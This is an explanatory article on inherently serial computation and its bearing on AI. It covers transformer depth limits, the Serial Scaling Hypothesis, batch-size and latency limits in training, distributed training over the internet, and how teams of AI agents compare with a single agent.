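A *cellular automaton* is a row of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. In the one called Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1, in which case it becomes 0. Starting from a single 1, with every cell not shown equal to 0, the first eight rows are:

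| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 |
| 7 | 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| 8 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 |

In row 3, the last three cells are all 1, so the middle one becomes 0 in row 4. The obvious way to reach row 100 is to apply the rule 99 times. With one processor per cell, each row would take a single step, but row 100 still could not be computed until row 99 was complete. Liu and colleagues use Rule 110 as their simplest case of an inherently serial problem. With a suitable starting row, it can imitate any computer program, so a general shortcut for Rule 110 would be a shortcut for every program.

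A large lookup table makes it possible to skip rows. A cell's value ten rows later depends on 21 cells of the current row, so jumping ten rows at a time would take a table with 2²¹ entries, or about 2 million. Jumping all 99 rows would take 2¹⁹⁹ entries, or about 8 × 10⁵⁹. Liu and colleagues describe this as a common pattern in complexity theory, where a shallower network can do the same job only if it is exponentially wider.

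Other automata have a shortcut that takes little computation. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. On an endless row, a cell's value 64 rows later depends only on the current values of the two cells 64 places to its left and right, and the same is true for every power of two. Since 99 = 64 + 32 + 2 + 1, four jumps lead from row 1 to row 100. The two rules look equally simple and equally sequential, and it takes mathematics to discover that only one of them allows this shortcut.

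Extra processors can speed up even Rule 110, although the term "inherently serial" can suggest that they are useless. On a row of 1,000 cells, a single processor needs 99,000 updates to reach row 100, while 1,000 processors finish in the time needed for 99 updates. The theory implies that the speedup eventually stops, but it may be very large before then.

### Why a single pass through a transformer has fixed depth

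A transformer applies the same number of layers to every input. Llama-405B applies 126, whether the text is ten tokens long or a hundred thousand. A longer text requires more arithmetic in each layer, but it barely lengthens the chain of steps that each depend on the one before. If the number of dependent steps a puzzle requires grows with its size, a large enough puzzle will require more steps than one pass contains.

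Theorists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve, in a single pass, only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with ordinary logic gates and gates that take a majority vote. TC⁰ lies inside NC, the class of problems that split well among processors. Unless the two classes turn out to be equal, a single pass cannot solve even some of the problems that split well.

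William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who proved some of these results, drew a broader conclusion that they called the *parallelism tradeoff*. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, any model that runs well in parallel must fail on inherently serial problems. Transformers replaced recurrent networks because developers could train them in parallel, and the tradeoff implies that this property also limits what they can compute in one pass. State-space models such as Mamba, which process text differently, have the same limit.

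A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate reasoning, known as *chain of thought*. Each token it writes adds another pass through its layers. If Llama-405B writes 1,000 tokens before answering, its calculation can form a chain of 126,000 layers. On Rule 110, a model could write out row after row, looking at only three cells of the row above for each new cell. But the extra depth takes time, so the hardware limit on tokens per second also limits how quickly a model can work through a long argument.

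Liu and colleagues prove that the repeated rounds of text diffusion add only a constant amount of serial computation. If the refining network can solve only TC⁰ problems, a diffusion model built on it has the same limit however many rounds it runs. They point out that one diffusion language model did about equally well with 32 rounds and with 1,024. The theorem assumes that the network is well trained with the standard objective and that the answer does not become more complex as the problem grows, so other kinds of repeated refinement might still add more serial computation.

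### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues applied this theory to the future of machine learning. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis states that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and modelling systems that change over time, "increasing parallel computation alone is insufficient" and progress also requires more serial computation. They call a problem *parallel* if a circuit of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. These problems form the class NC, and they call all others *inherently serial*.

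The paper's example from physics is predicting the motion of many particles. Billiard balls that bounce off walls and one another can in principle simulate any computer, so a method that could accurately predict every such arrangement without following the collisions would also predict the output of any program without running it. The same difficulty arises in video. When a ball rolls behind a wall, a model can update a stored record of its position and speed, but without that record it has to replay every collision since the ball was last visible. The paper suggests that this difficulty may be why video generators often produce physically impossible scenes.

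In a sequential decision problem, such as making a robot walk, each action changes the situation for the next one. Liu and colleagues prove that in some of these problems, even choosing a nearly optimal action is inherently serial. Learning a strategy also involves long chains of steps, because the situation at step 500 usually depends on the previous 499. Running a thousand trials at once gives a more reliable average score but doesn't make any trial finish sooner.

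They also cite an experiment on a simulated humanoid in which a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, despite having only about a hundredth as many weights. This is good evidence that depth is valuable, but it does not show that walking is inherently serial, because a network with 8 layers still has a fixed depth.

The example for question answering is school mathematics. A word problem can be drawn as a graph in which each quantity depends on earlier ones, and solving it resembles the circuit value problem with arithmetic in place of logic. Liu and colleagues also cite experiments in which a model used the same number of tokens either to write one long chain of reasoning or to write several shorter ones and take a majority vote on the answer. The long chains were consistently more accurate on four sets of mathematics problems. On a test of graduate-level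 science, accuracy kept rising with longer chains until the text reached the model's maximum length, while the gains from voting levelled off.

This is the most relevant evidence for current AI, but it covers only a weak form of parallel work, in which copies vote but do not divide the problem, check one another's reasoning or exchange partial results. P-completeness also applies only loosely to school problems, because the theory is about problems that grow without limit and a school problem usually has only a few steps.

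Based on this hypothesis, Liu and colleagues recommend investing in faster processors and in models with recurrent parts, which can repeat a calculation as often as a problem requires. They concede that such models are harder to train, because small changes can grow or fade over many repetitions. They also advise against giving a model too little time to reason. Models appear to learn both quick rules of thumb and slower, more general procedures, and a short limit forces them to use the rules of thumb.

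### Whether the theory is secure

The hypothesis depends on P and NC being different, which nobody had proved when the theory was applied to machine learning or by July 2026. In a comment on the post by Limaye and Husfeldt, the complexity theorist Eric Allender wrote that it would be important to determine which of the standard classes are distinct. One of the classes he listed is L, the problems a computer can solve with very little memory. NC contains L, so a proof that P differs from NC would also show that P differs from L.

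On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP differs from VNP, which means roughly that some polynomials are easy to define but hard to compute. This confirmed a conjecture from 1979, but as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out, it does not show that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. That question was still open in early December, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026). The proofs do not settle whether every problem in P can be split efficiently among processors, and an answer to P versus NP would not by itself settle it either.

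Liu and colleagues state their assumption, but they also call transformers and similar models "provably incapable" of solving general instances of their four kinds of problem. That claim is too strong, because the proof shows only that a single pass cannot solve problems outside TC⁰, and nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

Another result from the autumn suggests that long agreement among experts is weaker evidence for such assumptions than it seemed a year earlier. For about 25 years, most researchers accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic published a similar result hours later. Port estimated in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, a commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, that thousands of theoretical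 works had relied on the hypothesis. P = NC would be a much bigger surprise, because it would mean that every problem with an efficient algorithm also has a very fast parallel one.

It can be hard to tell which problems are serial. *Bipartite matching* asks, for example, whether every worker in a group can have a different job that they are qualified to do. The textbook methods add one pair at a time, and the choices at each step depend on the earlier ones. But researchers found in the 1980s that parallel processors could solve the problem quickly using random numbers. In June 2026, *Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for randomness by turning the question into a calculation on a large matrix. Liu and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a problem whose steps form an obvious chain is probably inherently serial. Matching shows that this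 rule can mislead, because the chain came from the textbook methods and not from the problem itself.

A small change to a problem can also determine whether it splits well. *Maximum flow* asks how much a network of pipes can carry. Readers of *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, a post by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, discussed two versions of it. The problem is P-complete if the pipes' capacities are written in ordinary notation, which lets a short input contain enormous numbers. It is in NC if each capacity is written as a row of strokes, which keeps the numbers small compared with the length of the input.

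Membership of NC does not guarantee a useful program either, because complexity classes describe how the resources needed grow with the size of a problem, and a problem of practical size may still need too many. By Limaye and Husfeldt's formulas, the new matching method needs a matrix of 225 rows and 252 columns for three workers and three jobs. For 100 of each, the matrix would have about 10 billion rows and 10 billion columns. When a reader asked whether results like this matter for GPUs and machine learning, Allender answered that in his opinion they do not, although he found the result extremely interesting.

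### Typical cases and approximate answers

P-completeness concerns the worst case. If a row of Rule 110 contains only zeros, every later row does too, so anyone can write down row 100 immediately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases that occur in practice, even when the general problem is inherently serial.

An approximate answer may also be enough. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a gas tank without following each molecule. Liu and colleagues recommend reformulating serial problems in this way where possible. For example, a system that learns to make decisions can look a limited number of steps ahead and estimate the value of what follows. Approximation weakens the hypothesis considerably, because much of what people call intelligence is finding a good enough answer without working through every step. It helps less in a mathematical proof,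 where one wrong step can invalidate the rest.

The hypothesis also has few implications for the hardest problems. Some of these seem to require searching an exponentially growing number of possibilities, where the total amount of computation matters more than its depth. Such searches can often be divided among processors that test different candidates. More processors may therefore be very useful in looking for a new drug molecule or a counterexample to a conjecture, even though each test has its own chain of steps.

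### Yudkowsky's argument and Cannell's reply

In the debate over AI risk, Yudkowsky similarly argued that a mind more powerful than the human brain could run on much less compute, partly because modern chips carry out dependent steps far faster than brain cells do. A fast serial processor can do the work of many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but adding slow processors cannot match its speed on a long chain of dependent steps. Some tasks that a chip can do easily should therefore be extremely hard for a brain.

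An ordinary processor can update a 64-cell row of the cellular automaton Rule 110 with a handful of instructions, so it could produce a billion rows in a few seconds. A machine whose parts act 100 times per second, near the top of the range for neurons, would need at least 10 million seconds (nearly four months) if it worked row by row, however many parts it had.

In a 2023 reply, Cannell called the argument naive. He pointed out that a large modern chip has about 100 billion transistors, and that a purely serial processor uses all of them to carry out one instruction per clock cycle. The same circuitry could perform tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of low-precision operations per cycle if it were built as matrix-multiplication units, and might perform billions if it were arranged more like a brain. In Cannell's view, physics allows only parallel computation to be efficient, and serial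 programming is "a convenient myth" that makes programmers' work easier. He added that the leading AI systems were all GPU simulations of shallow, highly parallel networks, and that transformers were in one sense shallower than the brain because they were not recurrent.

His count of operations measures how much work a chip gets from its transistors, not how long a chain takes. A processor that leaves nearly all its transistors idle while running Rule 110 still finishes months before the machine that works at the speed of brain cells. Cannell's point about existing AI is stronger. As Erdil's calculation showed, a language model needs milliseconds for each token, so it gets only a small part of the chip's serial advantage. It can get much more by writing and running an ordinary program, but human programmers can do that too.

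One of Cannell's readers did not think Yudkowsky's basic argument was naive. The reader wrote that long, fast chains of serial steps make possible some algorithms that are hard to run on a brain, so systems that use them will obviously have some abilities that humans lack. The reader objected only when Yudkowsky also implied a million-fold advantage on tasks that matter. That would require serial algorithms vastly better than the brain's at those tasks, and nobody in the exchange showed that such algorithms exist.

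Board games are the closest thing to a test. Yudkowsky cited AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any person, as a sign that an AI could be much more efficient than the brain. Cannell replied that Go is simple enough for a small, fast network to capture, and that most of the brain's capacity is wasted on it. He expected size to matter more in the real world, which is far more complex. Another reader objected that the best Go programs also search through possible moves before choosing one, rather than relying on a network alone. Liu and colleagues cite similar results for the board game Hex, where programs kept improving as they searched more positions and achieved perfect play only with search.

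These results do not isolate the value of serial speed, because searching more positions uses more total compute as well as a longer chain of sequential steps, and programmers can divide part of the search among processors. Liu and colleagues propose that benchmarks separate inherently serial problems from others, which would let researchers compare what a longer chain and more processors each add on the same task.

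## Training one model on very many chips

A single step in training a large language model can occupy tens of thousands of chips working in parallel, but the steps have to happen in order. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the tokens that came next. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate the *gradient*, which is how much the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The training program uses the gradient to adjust every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so it cannot begin until the current one has finished.

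### How the chips share a step

In *data parallelism*, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups average their gradients before updating the weights. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that each copy must receive about two numbers per weight at every step. For Falcon-180B, an open model with 180 billion weights, that is about 360 billion numbers.

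*Tensor parallelism* splits the weights of each layer among several chips. Companies also use this method to speed up a single running copy of a model. The chips have to exchange partial results after every one or two matrix multiplications, so developers usually limit the method to small groups of chips with very fast links.

*Pipeline parallelism* assigns successive blocks of layers to different chips. Each chip passes its results to the next, which takes little communication. But if the whole batch moves through together, only one chip works at a time. Developers therefore split the batch into smaller pieces and feed them in one after another. With *s* chips and *m* pieces, each chip is idle for (*s* − 1)/(*s* − 1 + *m*) of the time. Eight chips are idle 88% of the time with a single piece and 18% of the time with 32. A newer schedule can fill the remaining idle time with parts of the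 gradient calculation that no other chip depends on.

Some models are *mixtures of experts*, in which each token uses only a few of the many sub-networks in a layer. Developers can put these sub-networks on different chips and send each token's data to the chips that hold the ones it uses.

Developers combine these methods in large runs because each one requires more communication between chips the more heavily it is used. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Falcon-180B's developers used 64 copies of the model, cut each copy into eight pipeline stages and split each stage among eight chips, for a total of 4,096 GPUs. Chips can work on different texts in a batch and different parts of a layer at the same time, but each text must still pass through the layers in order, and the training steps must still happen one after another.

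### Why larger batches stop helping

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in batches of 30 million. The run takes a million steps, and at five seconds per step it lasts 58 days. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, at about 235,000 steps with batches of 63 million tokens. Extra chips can shorten the 58-day run only by finishing each step sooner or by processing larger batches, which reduces the number of steps.

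Larger batches help because a gradient is an estimate, much like an opinion poll. With a small batch the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch halves the number of steps. Once the estimate is accurate, more text barely changes it. The *critical batch size* marks the point where the benefit begins to fall away. A standard approximation is:

steps needed = fewest possible steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

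The critical size isn't a sharp limit. A run at that size needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of text.

The critical batch size also grows with the length of the run. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a fit in which it is 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens, where *D* is the total number of training tokens, and hardly depends on model size. Epoch AI quotes a similar formula with 17.75 in place of 22.91. For a run of 30 trillion tokens, the two formulas give critical batch sizes of 49 million and 38 million tokens.

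With a critical size of 45 million tokens, doubling the batch in the example to 60 million would cut the run from a million steps to 700,000, not 500,000. If each step still took five seconds, the run would last about 40 days and use 42 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion. Even with unlimited chips and text, larger batches could not shorten the run to less than 400,000 steps, or 23 days. These estimates are a long extrapolation, because the first formula comes from experiments on a model with only 302 million weights.

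The formula also implies that training on more tokens takes more sequential steps, even if the batch is kept at the critical size. With ten times as many tokens, the number of steps rises by a factor of about 3.4.

Enlarging batches as training proceeds can reduce the number of steps. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size during training and found that it changed as the model learned. They started with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size grew. A model with a billion weights trained this way reached a slightly better result than in its original training run, with 43% fewer steps.

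### The shortest possible step

The other way to finish sooner is to shorten each step by dividing it among more chips. But the data still has to pass through every layer in order, forwards and then backwards. In a model with 120 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, that means 480 multiplications in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow nine microseconds for each, to cover the fixed delays inside the chips and between them. A step therefore takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, however many chips share it.

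This minimum is more than a thousand times shorter than the five-second step in the example, and a million steps at that speed would take 72 minutes. No developer could get close to this, because each chip's share of the work would become so small that the chips would spend most of their time moving data. Adding chips would still speed up the run, but by less each time.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these limits to estimate the largest run that could finish in three months. They assumed that developers train a model on about 20 tokens per weight, so a larger model needs more steps and each step has to be shorter. On Nvidia's H100 chips, they found that efficiency would begin to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest known run at the time. Above roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in three months. A run at that limit would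 train a model with 400 trillion weights in about two billion steps of about four milliseconds each.

The estimates depend heavily on batch size because the feasible amount of compute rises with its square, so doubling the batch allows four times as much compute. A few days before the paper came out, other researchers published the formula that Epoch AI quotes, in which the critical batch size grows faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed. With that formula, Epoch AI moved the point where efficiency begins to fall from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A more generous assumption in the original paper gives 3 × 10³³ FLOP, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that assumption rather optimistic.

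Developers may run out of money before they reach these limits. At rental prices from September 2024, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars. Given the revised estimate, latency is therefore a weak reason to expect training runs to stop growing soon, although it still sets a firm limit on how quickly any single run could finish.

### Training across distant sites

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assumed that chips never fail. If each of 1.2 million chips failed once a year, one would fail about every 26 seconds. A Google study, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), simulated training at this failure rate. Ordinary data-parallel training spent 58% of its time on useful work, even though it could drop failed chips and continue. Dividing the chips into eight loosely connected groups raised this share to 88%.

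Loose connections also let developers put the groups far apart, which may help when no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that companies will first build sites of several gigawatts.

The main obstacle is communication. A typical home internet connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, uploading one ordinary update of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

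DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces how often the sites communicate. All sites start with the same weights, and each takes many ordinary training steps on its own share of the data. The sites then average the changes in their weights and use the average as the gradient for one larger "outer" step, which also continues partly in the direction of earlier outer steps. Every site continues from the resulting weights. With 500 ordinary steps between exchanges, the 5,000 years of communication would shrink to about ten years.

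Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose contributors exchanged updates over the internet after every 30 steps. Each contributor sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each, which made each message over 146 times smaller. Contributors recorded what they left out and added most of it to the next update.

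Later versions of DiLoCo also reduce waiting. One sends the weights in portions while training continues. In Google's decoupled version, a central program merges whatever updates have arrived, so a slow or broken site does not hold up the others. ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부…AI 인프라 판 흔든다* (2026) reports that Google used this version to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

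The evidence on how splitting training across sites affects quality is mixed. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight with DiLoCo has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single site to match its result. Douillard and colleagues found almost no loss of quality with eight groups, on models of up to 9 billion weights, and report that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow. Nobody has published a test at the scale of the leading models.

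These methods do little to shorten the serial part of training. Each site still takes its steps in order, and adding sites works much like enlarging the batch, so the benefit eventually fades in the same way.

### The largest models trained over the internet

Lidin and colleagues compared their model with two others trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary data centres. The compute figures below use the common rule of six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%.

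| Model | Where trained | Weights (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 | 1.0 | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 | 1.2 | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 | 1.1 | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 | 1.4 | 5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 | 2.0 | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

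Covenant-72B is a large improvement on the earlier internet-trained models and roughly matches the two trained in data centres, although it did worse than both on some other tests. The models used different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so it is a modest standard for a model from 2026.

Covenant's claim to be the largest is disputed. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a 107-billion-weight model in July 2025 using *DiLoCoX* (2025), another low-communication method. The company said it would retrain the model in public and release the weights and test results. In July 2026, Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) still gave the record to Covenant's 72-billion-weight run.

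The gap to the leading models is much larger in compute than in number of weights. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of models such as xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B falls within the range it gave for those runs. Even the small team behind Marin, an open research project, has planned a bigger run. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion weights per token and is due to train on 18 trillion tokens in about three months, which would take roughly five times Covenant-72B's compute.

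Training runs over the internet have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading runs. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips to do so this decade. The methods may matter more to large companies that want to train one model across several of their own sites, since they already have the chips and much faster links.

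### Gwern's serial-training scenario

All of these projects assume that training will continue to use large batches. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* (2024), Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked what would happen if it did not. Gwern noted that companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres for moderately parallel work, and suggested that adding GPUs to a single run would probably stop helping at around a million.

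He considered two ways training might change. Developers might train models mainly on the results of searches through many possible solutions. Such searches usually divide well among processors, so the existing data centres would remain useful. Alternatively, training might become highly serial. This could happen if a new training method learned much more from each example but was hard to divide among machines, or if recurrent networks returned. It could also happen if models learned best from millions or billions of very small steps, or if a program chose or created each new example according to what the model had just learned.

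In the serial case, a run might be able to use only a few dozen or a few hundred GPUs. Adding more would slow it down by introducing delays, so the rest of the data centre would do less important work. Whoever had the fastest chip for a single step would have the advantage. Gwern imagined a chip that completed a step in one millisecond while Nvidia's B200 took 50. A run that lasted half a year on the fast chip would take a rival using B200s 25 years. He put the probability of a serial shift below 25%, but thought that a company investing over $100 billion should spend perhaps $100 million to insure against it, for example by buying options on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips.

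The 25-year figure holds only if the rival has to take the same steps and cannot buy similar chips. Gwern recognised that rivals might get their own fast chips or run the work in parallel, even if that was very inefficient. The 50-fold speedup was also hypothetical. He cited a Cerebras example in which one round of a scientific calculation took 28 microseconds instead of about 2,000. He called this over 200 times faster, but the figures work out to about 70, and the comparison was with ordinary processors rather than GPUs. The gap has since proved much smaller for running finished models, as OpenAI's Ultrafast services on both kinds of chip show.

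### Whether training has become more serial

The large published runs since then don't fit the serial scenario. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of 63 million tokens, and Google's work on DiLoCo has made it easier to spread a run over many chips. The growth of *reinforcement learning* has been a bigger change. In this method, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

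This kind of training accounts for part of the recent progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from figures OpenAI published in November 2026 that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after the initial stage on text. The initial stage, which accounts for most of the examples above, began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz noted a concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be a measurement artefact, but doubted that it was.

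Reinforcement learning does lengthen the chain within each step. A model must write its reasoning one token at a time before its answer can be scored. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 30,000 tokens takes ten minutes, or 120 times as long as the five-second step in the earlier example. If the training program waits for every attempt to finish, each step takes at least as long as the longest attempt.

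Developers can avoid some of the waiting by letting copies of the model generate attempts with slightly outdated weights, often two to five updates behind, according to Epoch AI. If each attempt takes ten minutes, a lag of five updates would allow an update every two minutes, and 10,000 updates would take about two weeks. A longer lag would allow faster updates, but the model would learn from attempts by an older version of itself.

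The attempts are easy to run in parallel because none depends on another. INTELLECT-2, a project to train a model with 32 billion weights, collected attempts from more than 800 separate machines or groups of machines. Producing the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights. This work is much closer to Gwern's search scenario than to his serial one, since there are always more attempts for a large data centre to produce.

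Serial speed has nevertheless become more valuable in training. If faster hardware cut the ten-minute attempts to one minute, the two weeks of updates could shrink to about a day and a half, provided the rest of the system kept up. Extra GPUs at the standard speed could not achieve this, although they would let the model learn from more attempts in each update.

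## What teams of AI agents achieve beyond a single agent

Running many attempts at once is also useful after training has finished. A user can give the same problem to many instances of a model, let each one work alone and keep a correct answer if any of them finds one. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

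chance of success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time. A hundred attempts would all fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, which leaves an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before. The first 50 bring the chance to 64%, and going from 100 attempts to 200 raises it only from 87% to 98%.

The calculation is useful only if somebody can recognise the correct answer. A program can check a formal proof or test code, but many questions have no such checker, and a checker can make mistakes. If a checker accepted 1% of incorrect answers, a hundred attempts by a model that is right 2% of the time would on average produce two correct answers and about one incorrect answer that passed, so about a third of the accepted answers would be wrong. Without a checker, the user could take a majority vote, but a model that is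 right so rarely may well give some wrong answer more often than the right one.

The formula also assumes that the attempts fail independently, but instances of one model have identical weights and tend to make the same mistakes. The 2% success rate might be an average over many problems, half of which the model solves 4% of the time and half of which it never solves because it always misunderstands them in the same way. A hundred attempts at each problem would then solve about 98% of the first half and none of the second, which is about 49% overall instead of the 87% the formula gives.

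### How agents work together

An *agent team*, which the press often calls a swarm, consists of several instances that divide a task and exchange messages. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, a root agent assigns parts of the task to subagents, which work at the same time, and then combines their results. This suits tasks with independent parts, such as reading different areas of a large program. Other teams have no leader, and their members post findings to a shared log or message board.

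Messages between agents can help even when a task doesn't split into independent parts. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, explain why with a simple model. A task has several stages, each building on the one before. An agent working alone has to complete every stage itself, but in a team, whoever finishes a stage first shares the result, and everyone starts the next stage from there. Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first stage and nine for the second, while another needs nine hours for the first and one for the second. Each would take ten hours alone, but together they would take two.

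The advantage grows with the number of stages. If a task has ten stages and each takes an agent an average of one hour, with a lot of random variation, the fastest of five separate agents would finish in about six and a half hours, while a team of five would finish in about two. But the model assumes that agents can tell when a stage is complete, that sharing results takes no time or effort, and that agents keep searching in different directions afterwards. If a hundred agents copied one another so much that they made only ten distinct attempts, the 87% chance in the earlier example would fall to 18%.

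Teams also lose information when one agent reports to another, because the report only summarizes the first agent's *context*, the text it can use at a given moment, including its instructions and earlier reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) apply the data processing inequality, a standard result from information theory. It implies that a message written from a text cannot contain more information about the right answer than the text itself. One agent that had the whole text and used it perfectly would therefore do at least as well as agents that relied on one another's messages.

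Real models do not use long texts perfectly, and a team can give each agent a shorter text with less irrelevant material. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* adds that separate contexts let a team use more tokens than one model could handle in a single context. The inequality also has little bearing on tasks in which agents gather new information, such as by running experiments, because a single agent would first need time to run them all.

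Agents working on the same thing can also get in one another's way. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a test by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Cursor had an old and a new version of its agent team rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from the 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the internet. In the new version, planner agents divide the goal into smaller and smaller tasks, and worker agents write the code.

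When the old and new teams both ran on the model Grok 4.5, the old team submitted 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new team. Most of this work was wasted because the changes conflicted more than 70,000 times. On one file, 1,173 agents produced 7,771 conflicts. The old team also ended up with three packages for the same database language. The new team, which recorded its decisions in shared documents and had a neutral agent settle disputes, had fewer than 1,000 conflicts.

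Across all the models Cursor tried, the new version passed 73% to 85% of the tests after four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one, and it later passed all of them. This is good evidence that organisation matters, but both versions were teams. Even the runs that Cursor labelled "solo" used a team, with the same model for planners and workers, so the results do not show how a single agent would have done.

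### Whether teams are faster

A team of agents could be faster than a single agent, cheaper, or able to do things that no single agent can. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others. Speed has the best support, and it is the main reason Noam Brown, who works on agent teams at OpenAI, gives for using them. He said in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*) that models give better answers when they think for longer, but that users will not wait three years for a response. Having several agents think at once shortens the wait. He conceded that this is less efficient, because no single agent has all the context.

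*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) compared a team of AI agents with a single agent on a planning task. The team's six agents adjusted the programs of robots on two floors to keep the robots from colliding, and each agent saw only its own floor. The team took 656 seconds on average. The same work would have taken 1,632 seconds if the agents had worked one at a time, so working in parallel made them about 2.5 times as fast. A single agent in charge of both floors took about 1,150 seconds, which was less than the team's total working time but longer than the team took to finish. The single agent met the quality targets on both floors in 9 of 20 runs, while the team met them in 19.

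A very short deadline can remove a team's advantage. *Avalon-M1* (2026) gave a single agent and a team of up to eight specialists the same 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research a question. The team did worse only at three minutes, probably because it had to plan and assign the work first. The limit did not cover writing the final report, so the test left out the time needed to combine the specialists' findings.

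Anthropic reported tests of larger teams in the system card, or technical report, for its model Claude Opus 5.5. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and further agents added much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. This is consistent with the view that extra agents mainly save time, and the futurist Ramez Naam likewise concludes that they add more speed than intelligence.

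Speed also determines how much work a customer can buy before a deadline. In one experiment in *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team and a single agent each had 20 hours and a budget of $1,000 to speed up a program that runs a language model on Mac computers. The single agent managed to spend only $200 in that time. The team's program was close in speed to the single agent's when the team had spent the same amount, but the team went on to spend $509 and produced the faster program.

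### Whether teams are cheaper

Many reports of successful teams compare them with a single agent that used less computation. Epoch AI notes that the multi-agent version of Claude's research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, and attributes many of the improvements from agent teams to the extra computation. A fair comparison has to give the team and the single agent the same amount of computation.

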